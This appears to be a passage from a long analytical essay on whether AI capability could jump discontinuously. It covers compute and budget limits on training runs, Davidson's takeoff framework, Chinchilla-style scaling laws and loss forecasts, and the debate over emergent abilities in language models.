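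If Anthropic used the whole New Carlisle site for 100 days, it could do a training run with about five times the compute of Grok 4. It could also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year, but argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run at New Carlisle would use about 13 times Grok 4's compute.

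Budgets set a similar limit. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected at about $9 billion for 2025, or 18 times the cost of training Grok 4. OpenAI could spend all of that on one run only by cancelling its experiments, including those it would need to judge whether the run was likely to work. So a roughly tenfold step in raw compute looks possible for a few companies, but a hundredfold step would take more resources than any single developer controls.

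These limits change quickly. In 2020 Shah estimated that a run 500,000 times larger than GPT-3 would cost from the high hundreds of billions to the low trillions of dollars, which he thought was far beyond OpenAI's budget and probably beyond Google's. Epoch AI notes that by 2026 the whole industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. Most of that money doesn't go into training runs, and the spending has grown alongside the models, but spending such a sum on one project is less implausible now than it was in 2020.

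### Ways to take a larger step

The commenter's scenario combines a new idea with hardware that somebody has already built, and such hardware exists. OpenAI disclosed that the computing capacity it used grew nearly tenfold in two years, from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The later chips also did more computation per watt. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's largest training run grew only about threefold, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch warned in 2025 that the growth of training runs could "come back with a vengeance" for this reason, and Astra may be the first sign of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also spoke of OpenAI's plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

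Past cases give some idea of how quickly developers can scale up a new method when they have spare hardware. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind BERT and the GPT models, in June 2017. It took three years and several generations of models before anyone trained one as large as GPT-3. Epoch tentatively suggests that AI as a whole had spare hardware between 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small compared with what people could have run, and that this led to several years of faster growth in compute. Developers scaled up reasoning training more quickly. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would give a model about thirty times as much as one from six months earlier. Epoch expected this pace to last not much more than a year, because post-training would soon account for most of the cost.

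DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are the one real precedent for a leap. They used so much compute in 2017 that Epoch leaves them out when it fits its preferred trend. Most of that compute went to simulating games, which need no collected data and end with a clear winner. DeepMind could therefore add hardware without most of the preparation that held OpenAI back with GPT-5. If a future method works equally well without preparation and applies to everything, I would expect the first premise to be in more doubt than it ever has been with language models.

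Shah agreed that insight alone rarely causes a direct jump in capability. The commenter attributed this to people trying new things at small scale first, so that a new idea always gets more and more resources before it overtakes the old one. This assumes that the small trial shows promise, which it might not if the method's advantage appears only at large scale. In 2025 work on the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the previous decade's efficiency gains came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

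A new method could be no better than the old one at 10²¹ FLOP but have an advantage that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP it would match the old method run with twice as much compute, and at 10²⁷ it would match the old method run with 64 times as much. A developer who tested it only at 10²¹ FLOP would discard it. Going straight from there to 10²⁷ would increase effective compute 64 million times, with only a millionfold increase in operations.

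The advantage still grows gradually with compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP the method is already worth 32 times as much compute, and any developer that tests it at several smaller sizes, such as 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴, will see the advantage increasing. Developers run such tests to decide whether a big run is worth the money. But the method widens the gap between neighbouring models. A tenfold step in compute becomes a 20-fold step in effective compute, and a hundredfold step becomes a 400-fold one. A cruder model still comes first, but it is much cruder than the difference in compute alone suggests.

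Governments could take a larger step than companies. The commenter quoted earlier estimated that a secret trillion-dollar project would be 10,000 times ahead of the projects of the day. Today $1 trillion would buy about 20 million H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices, and a 100-day training run on them would use about 140 times as much compute as Grok 4's. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, that is about three years of growth. If construction takes two years, the project would end up only about one year ahead of the trend, because other developers' compute would grow in the meantime.

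Seizing chips would be quicker than buying them. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch thinks that most AI compute still doesn't go to frontier developers. The American government could in principle take over much of that stock within months. The chips are of different makes and in many different places, so a single training run across all of them would be very hard to organise. Ideally, the government would also use 1% of the capacity for a trial run. Seizure seems the most feasible route to a hundredfold step, but it depends on politics, so trends in compute are of little use in estimating how likely it is.

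Developers may have less idle or borrowed hardware to use for a sudden large run in the future. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is half the rate at which training runs have grown. Developers have outpaced the chip industry partly by taking a bigger share of its output. Epoch expects the top developers to capture a much larger share of global compute within a few years, after which their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

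A long pause in large training runs would let the slack build up again. Suppose governments forbid them for three years but chip production continues, and a developer's hardware grows 2.5 times a year, to about 16 times what it was. Algorithms would probably improve too. They have recently multiplied effective compute by about 2.5 a year, according to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides by Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff. If researchers could keep up that pace without large runs, which is doubtful, the first run after the pause could use about 250 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

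By AI Impacts' definition this isn't a discontinuity, since the field would have gained more if it had never paused. But nobody would have seen any of the models in between. Requiring developers to scale up in stages when the pause ends would produce those models, but in quick succession. Four fourfold steps would cover the 250-fold increase, and the smaller runs would add the usual third to the compute. If the last run takes 100 days, the three before it take 25, six and less than two. The first premise would hold because all the cruder models would exist, but the third would barely hold because none would be much more than four months old when the final one arrived.

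### From steps to years

Davidson's framework turns all this into calendar time. He divides the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation by the speed at which developers cross it, and counts both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{gap in orders of magnitude}}{\text{orders of magnitude per year}}.$$

| Case | Gap | Speed per year | Time | Share of the gap crossed by one tenfold step |
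|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | about 3.5 | about 1.3 | about 3 years | 29% |
| Aggressive | about 1 | about 2 | about half a year | 100% |
| Conservative | about 8 | about 0.5 | about 16 years | 13% |

Over the decade before he made the slides, effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1. For the crossing, he expects the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3, because budgets and the world's supply of chips will start to limit it. He also expects AI to speed up research, raising the contribution from algorithms to 0.8 and from cheaper chips to 0.2. On this forecast, most of the growth comes from research, and limits on chip supply restrain it less than they have restrained training runs so far.

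In the median case, a tenfold step in training compute would cover less than half the gap. A developer limited to steps of that size would have to train at least three models on the way, over about three years, and it would be fairly safe to assume both the first and third premises. A hundredfold step would cover more than half the gap, and a 10,000-fold step would more than cover all of it.

Christiano's reply is much weaker in the aggressive case, where the whole gap is one order of magnitude of training compute. One of today's richest companies could cross that gap in a single run with existing types of hardware, without being more reckless than developers have been before. Even if no developer took an unusually large step, the model from six months earlier could automate only 20% of tasks.

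Davidson's reasons for taking a small gap seriously include the large effect of brain size on intelligence and the difficulty of automating just a fifth of a job when its tasks are closely connected. His reasons to expect a larger gap are the huge variety of tasks in the economy and AI being much better suited to some of them than to others. AI's abilities have been very uneven so far, so a gap of only one order of magnitude looks unlikely to me, but not unlikely enough to ignore. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 25%, and said that using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training plays a central role in those scenarios.

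His three-year estimate assumes that capability improves continuously with effective compute, so it isn't evidence that a cruder model will be nearly as good as its successor. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

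## Scaling laws for a model's loss

The best support for Davidson's assumption comes from measurements of loss, the quantity that pretraining directly reduces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave a probability of *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. Researchers average this over a large amount of text, usually text that the model didn't train on. A model that gave the right token a 50% probability every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

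### The first fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the size of the network by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, provided there was enough data. The trends covered more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the upper end. The researchers still expected them to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

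Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a network 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data, which turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had shrunk it on the same schedule for every length of run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

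### The formula and its exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a finished model's loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The two terms together are the reducible loss.

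The formula has held up better than the constants first published for it. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a chart, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Of the two exponents, β changed more, from 0.2849. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The early stop had also produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different dataset, set the two exponents equal and got 0.353, close to both corrected values.

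We can now work out how loss depends on compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. For a fixed *C*, a larger network means less data. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At the best balance, then, the two terms stay in a constant ratio as compute grows. Solving for *N* and *D* gives

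$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Putting these back into the two terms gives the same exponent for both, so

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With the corrected numbers, the exponent is about −0.178. For a run of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best balance is about 7 billion parameters and 144 billion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 2.17.

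| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss falls by | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 2.17 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 34% | 2.05 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 1.89 | 15.2% |

The original exponents would give cuts of about 10%, 30% and 76%. The typical probability here is a geometric average, and under the formula it can never exceed 16.2%, no matter how large the model is.

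Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller exponent for compute, about 0.05, because they fitted the whole loss rather than just the part above the floor, *E*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies that fit the loss without a floor get a similar exponent.

This law matters for the second premise mainly because it has no special point where loss drops suddenly. Every doubling of compute removes 12% of the remaining reducible loss. The cruder model in Christiano's funding argument, with about a quarter of the effective compute, would have 28% more reducible loss than its successor. If the successor is the model in the first row of the table, the cruder model's total loss is less than 5% higher. A trial run with 1% of the compute would produce a much cruder model, with about 2.3 times the reducible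 loss, but it would still be on the same curve. Progress along the curve is also slow, since halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, or 2.4 years of growth at the recent pace of five times a year.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger run

A correct forecast of a future training run is stronger evidence for a scaling law than a curve fitted to finished runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known such forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI fitted a law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which wasn't in the training data, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest of these smaller models used no more than about twice as much compute as GPT-2, so OpenAI could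 predict GPT-4's loss without a model anywhere near the size of GPT-3. However, OpenAI didn't give a number for the error or enough detail for anyone else to repeat the forecast.

Marin, a project that trains models in the open, has since made a better-documented forecast. Its Delphi suite is a series of models built from one recipe, meaning a fixed set of rules for the network's design, data and training settings. Marin predicted the loss of the largest, a run of 10²³ FLOP, from models trained with about 300 times less compute, and registered the forecast in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to the model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. By the corrected formula, a 0.2% difference in loss at that scale corresponds to only about a tenth more compute.

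The accuracy of the forecast depended on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs. Its predictions for the seven larger runs were off by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for Marin's own forecast. In the worked example, a tenfold step in compute lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats, so an error of 0.149 could easily hide the effect of a large step, although the comparison is rough because the two losses come from different text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows.

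*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) gives a better idea of how accurate scaling laws usually are. The researchers collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each time predicting the losses of the largest models in a family from those of smaller ones. The best error they typically got was about 4%. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to about 3.5 or 4%, so they don't think anyone should expect much better.

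An error of 4% matters because loss changes so slowly with compute. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 4% takes nearly five times as much compute, or about a year of growth at the recent pace. Some of the errors were much larger. When Choshen and colleagues borrowed the size terms from another family of models to predict the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT-175B, they missed by 37% starting from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% starting from a 30-billion-parameter one. In the OLMo family, the same method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints to within 1%. Carefully controlled runs can therefore give excellent forecasts, but an outsider who pieces together a law from published models may be far off.

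A developer can also check its forecast during the run. Choshen and colleagues found that developers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided the loss at each moment by the final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. For models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range in compute, the curves roughly coincided. The curves coincided only when the researchers kept the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the timescale over which the training program averages its updates the same at every size. Meta's Llama 2 models, which weren't trained this way, have curves of different shapes.

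This bears on the AlphaZero-style story, in which a network goes from poor to excellent during one large run. Under a fixed recipe, smaller runs already show most of the fall in loss seen in a large run, and at the same relative points in training. Over the sizes that Bergsma and colleagues tested, making the network bigger didn't make its learning curve more sudden, at least when measured by loss.

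### Bends, faults and new recipes

A power law can also fail because the real curve bends outside the range of the measurements. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues propose a formula that smoothly joins several power laws. They argue that ordinary power laws can't describe the inflection points that researchers observe on many downstream tasks, and even on some tasks that networks train on directly, such as multi-digit arithmetic.

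Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.1 up to 10²³ FLOP and 0.3 beyond it. A developer whose runs all lie well below that point will predict that a tenfold increase in compute beyond it cuts the reducible loss by 21%, but the real cut will be 50%. More small runs wouldn't help, because a curve well below its bend looks like one that never bends. Such a bend seems fairly unlikely in the loss on ordinary text over the ranges that developers have tested, since a sharp one would have ruined the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi. But a narrow skill such as arithmetic contributes so little to the average loss that the forecasts don't rule out a sharp bend there.

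Large runs can go wrong in ways that small ones don't. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), reusing a recipe that had been stable at 8 billion parameters. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss had many more sudden spikes than before, and after about 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens they became unavoidable. Limiting the size of the updates, restarting from a saved checkpoint and changing the optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters) all failed to fix the problem. Marin solved it by adding QK-Norm, a change to the network's design that keeps certain internal values from growing too large. An earlier trial at 70 billion parameters had been stable without QK-Norm, so size can't be the whole explanation.

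Bergsma and colleagues had a numerical fault in one of their 1.8-billion-parameter runs. The run's loss began to rise noticeably only after 90% of training, but comparing its loss curve with a smaller model's revealed the fault much earlier.

Such faults make a large model worse than its forecast, so by themselves they don't produce the jump that people worry about. But they can produce one indirectly. If a fault spoils an intermediate model and the developer fixes the fault only in the next, larger run, outsiders see a poor model followed by a very good one. A developer with a scaling law would at least know that the first model had fallen short of its forecast.

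A scaling law holds only for one training recipe, as the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues illustrates. Under the corrected formula, limited size added about 0.05 nats to Gopher's loss and limited data added about 0.13, while each added about 0.08 to Chinchilla's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that changing from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and four times the compute for one the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The change required no new hardware or new kind of network. A developer who found such an improvement just before a large run would get a stronger model than the old scaling law predicted.

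These laws also cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't yet have an equally well-established law, so a smooth fall in pretraining loss doesn't guarantee equally smooth progress in that stage.

### What an average can hide

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the second premise uncertain, because people buy a model for what it can do, not for its loss. In the worked example, 10,000 times the compute raises the typical probability of the right token only from 11.4% to 15.2%. The starting point is a few times GPT-2's compute and the end point is close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, so that range covers a very large difference in what models can do.

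Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a valuable skill can have almost no weight in it. Imagine that one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem. A larger model learns to solve these problems, and its probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by

$$\frac{\ln 99}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005 \text{ nats},$$

or about 0.02% of the total in the worked example. That is a tenth of the error in Marin's forecast, which was an unusually good one. The model has gone from hopeless to nearly perfect at something people might pay a great deal for, and nobody could see it in the loss.

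Training loss can also shift abruptly without the model suddenly learning or forgetting anything. This happened near the end of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, while the loss on separate test text stayed steady. Marin's method of shuffling the data had put similar documents close together, so the text the model was training on had changed.

A model's loss could fall smoothly with size even if the model acquires thousands of skills abruptly, each at a different size, because the small drops in loss could add up to a smooth curve. Loss would also fall smoothly if every skill improved gradually. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a successful forecast of the model's loss, but it also says that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

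## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

OpenAI's remark about capabilities that remain hard to predict describes a pattern that researchers had already documented. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers can predict a model's loss but not its specific capabilities. One of its examples is three-digit addition. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 80%. If valuable abilities generally appear this suddenly, a cruder model can be far less capable than its successor, and the second premise of Christiano's reply fails.

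### Scores that leave chance level

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance and then rises well above it. The paper's examples come from several families of models, including GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA.

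Many of the examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter version. LaMDA's scores rose sharply at 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² FLOP or less, but did much better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

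Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve with further scaling. This happened on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance without such a change by training a larger model, PaLM, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

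These graphs have very few points, though. The largest version of GPT-3 is 13 times the size of the next largest, and the largest PaLM is nearly nine times the size of the next. A score that climbs steadily over a tenfold range of compute will look like a sudden jump if nobody trains a model inside that range. So the results show that an ability can appear within a roughly tenfold step, but most of them don't show that it can appear within the fourfold step in Christiano's funding argument.

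### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law with the number of parameters *N*, where *c* and *a* are positive constants:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}.$$

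The model then gets each token right with probability $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also changes smoothly with size. But many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If the answer has *K* tokens and errors are independent, the expected score is

$$p^{K} = e^{-K\,\ell(N)}.$$

The independence assumption isn't true, as the researchers acknowledge, but it gives curves of the right shape. They compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is roughly *K*(1 − *p*), so it changes in proportion to the error rate. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures look like this:

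| Probability of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Probability of a wholly right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the exact-match score from 11% to 60%. The earlier rise from 0.50 to 0.80 was twice as large but added only about 11 points.

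Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model in the top row gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. Its developers would probably conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Exact match can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. But the usual grading for these tests also has a threshold, because the model gets a point only if it gives the right option its highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score has no such threshold because it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

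Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. By exact match, accuracy jumped sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the models improved steadily with size. When tested on more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

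For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work from published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases occurred under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two measures, since most of the claimed cases would fall under a very common measure anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other scores mostly showed no jump. They also rescored LaMDA on a few multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, and its jumps disappeared.

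The researchers knew of no reports of sudden abilities in image models, so they set out to produce some. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. They got another jump from networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models.

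Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said of AGI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That claim needs much more support than the paper provides, because someone would have to choose the right smooth measure in advance and know what level of it corresponds to AGI.

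### What a change of measure leaves unexplained

Users often care about the all-or-nothing score. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. Small errors also matter in long jobs. If a model has to complete 100 steps in a row, can't correct its mistakes, and gets each step right 95% of the time, it would finish fewer than one job in 100. At 99% it would finish 37%, and at 99.9% it would finish 90%. A company paying for finished jobs would experience a jump, even if the number of errors fell steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

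The addition scores allow a rough estimate of how far behind a cruder model would be. Under the exact-match formula, the negative logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss on the answer, whatever the answer's length. This logarithm fell from 2.53 at 13 billion parameters to 0.22 at 175 billion. Assuming a power law between those two sizes, a model with a quarter of GPT-3's parameters would have scored about 44%. It would also have used about a quarter of the compute, because the GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of data. A model that gets 44% of sums right is much worse than one that gets 80%, but it would already have shown some of the ability.

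Exact-match scoring explains the shape of the curve, but addition itself was also improving far faster than prediction in general. The loss on the sums fell by 91% while compute grew 13-fold. By the corrected formula for ordinary text, the same increase in compute removes only 37% of the reducible loss.

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation a year before Schaeffer's paper. They measured the loss on correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were at chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. Berti and colleagues also list four tasks on which scores jumped under measures that give partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation case is weaker evidence because its measure, BLEU, compares runs of words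 with a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is a sharp measure. It can give a perfect three-word translation a score of zero because the score depends on matching runs of four words.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for jumps that remain when researchers measure performance differently. The team trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On eight tasks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), scores stayed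 at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat until loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier but did not fall below 0.75 until the threshold. A model that knows nothing can get 0.75 on four-option questions by giving each option 25%, so before the threshold the models had only become less confident in wrong answers.

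Once loss falls below 2.2, scores climb gradually rather than jumping. A model just short of the threshold will show no sign of the ability, and one just past it will barely have it. Such a threshold makes forecasting much harder, but it doesn't make the larger of two models with similar compute suddenly powerful. The 2.2 figure applies only to this data and this way of dividing text into tokens, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will meet new thresholds.

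Finding a smooth measure after a jump doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the jump. A straight line fitted to the first two addition scores, 1% and 8%, against the logarithm of model size predicts 32% for GPT-3. The exact-match formula, fitted to the same two scores, predicts 72%, quite close to the actual 80%. Someone with the right formula could have anticipated most of the jump from models that were nearly useless at addition. But Schaeffer and colleagues published their analysis three years after GPT-3 came out, and a forecaster in 2020 would have had little reason to prefer one curve to the other. The formula's close prediction could also have been luck, since it was fitted to only two points.

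### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the continuing disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists other definitions, including any property a model has without being explicitly trained for it, and any property it learned from its pretraining data. An ability can be emergent by these definitions and still improve smoothly, so they have no bearing on whether a cruder model would be close to its successor in capability.

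Berti and colleagues think Schaeffer's case is weaker than its reputation suggests. They object that one of its main graphs shows accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest. That is fair, although the graph was meant to show that small models scored above zero. They also object to the test for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the full range of a set of scores by a typical difference between neighbouring models. They say Schaeffer and colleagues required a result above 100 to count as emergence. Most people would see a jump if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, but the result for those scores would be only 8.5.

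Newer experiments have found sharp changes that don't depend on how answers are scored. In one that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the data, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds showed up in the loss on separate test text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism of all-or-nothing scoring but reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that a model's random starting point can also determine whether a curve looks smooth or sudden.

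According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 published models on six well-known tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores did not jump sharply with model size on any of the twelve tests, although the curves were wavy and some declined among the largest models. The researchers allowed for differences in design, but pooling thousands of models could still blur a jump that comes at a different size in each model family. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that general ability usually jumps at a particular size.

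Researchers in 2026 have not settled the question, but they have better standards for judging a claimed jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump still appears with a different measure, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are treated separately. It also recommends checking whether something inside the network changes with the jump. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list haven't been checked for such an internal change. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical understanding of emergent abilities as still very limited.

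Scoring methods probably exaggerated many of the jumps reported in 2022, but some abilities do seem to have thresholds. The clearest examples of thresholds under continuous measures come from artificial data or fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

### One task or many

A jump in three-digit addition wouldn't transform the world. The argument for a discontinuity holds only if many valuable abilities arrive in the same step.

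Suppose there are 1,000 valuable tasks, and each goes from impossible to reliable at a particular amount of training compute. If those amounts are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, a model at the top of the range can do all 1,000 tasks, and a cruder model with a quarter of its compute can do about 850, even though each ability appears suddenly. But if all 1,000 tasks depend on one skill that the cruder model lacks, it may be able to do none of them.

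The abilities in Wei and colleagues' list appear at widely different scales, even among fairly simple language tasks. GPT-3 models began to manage three-digit addition at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but four- and five-digit addition only at 3.1 × 10²³. The Word in Context test took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 100 times as much as three-digit addition. The scale also depends on the training method. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which two larger models, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not.

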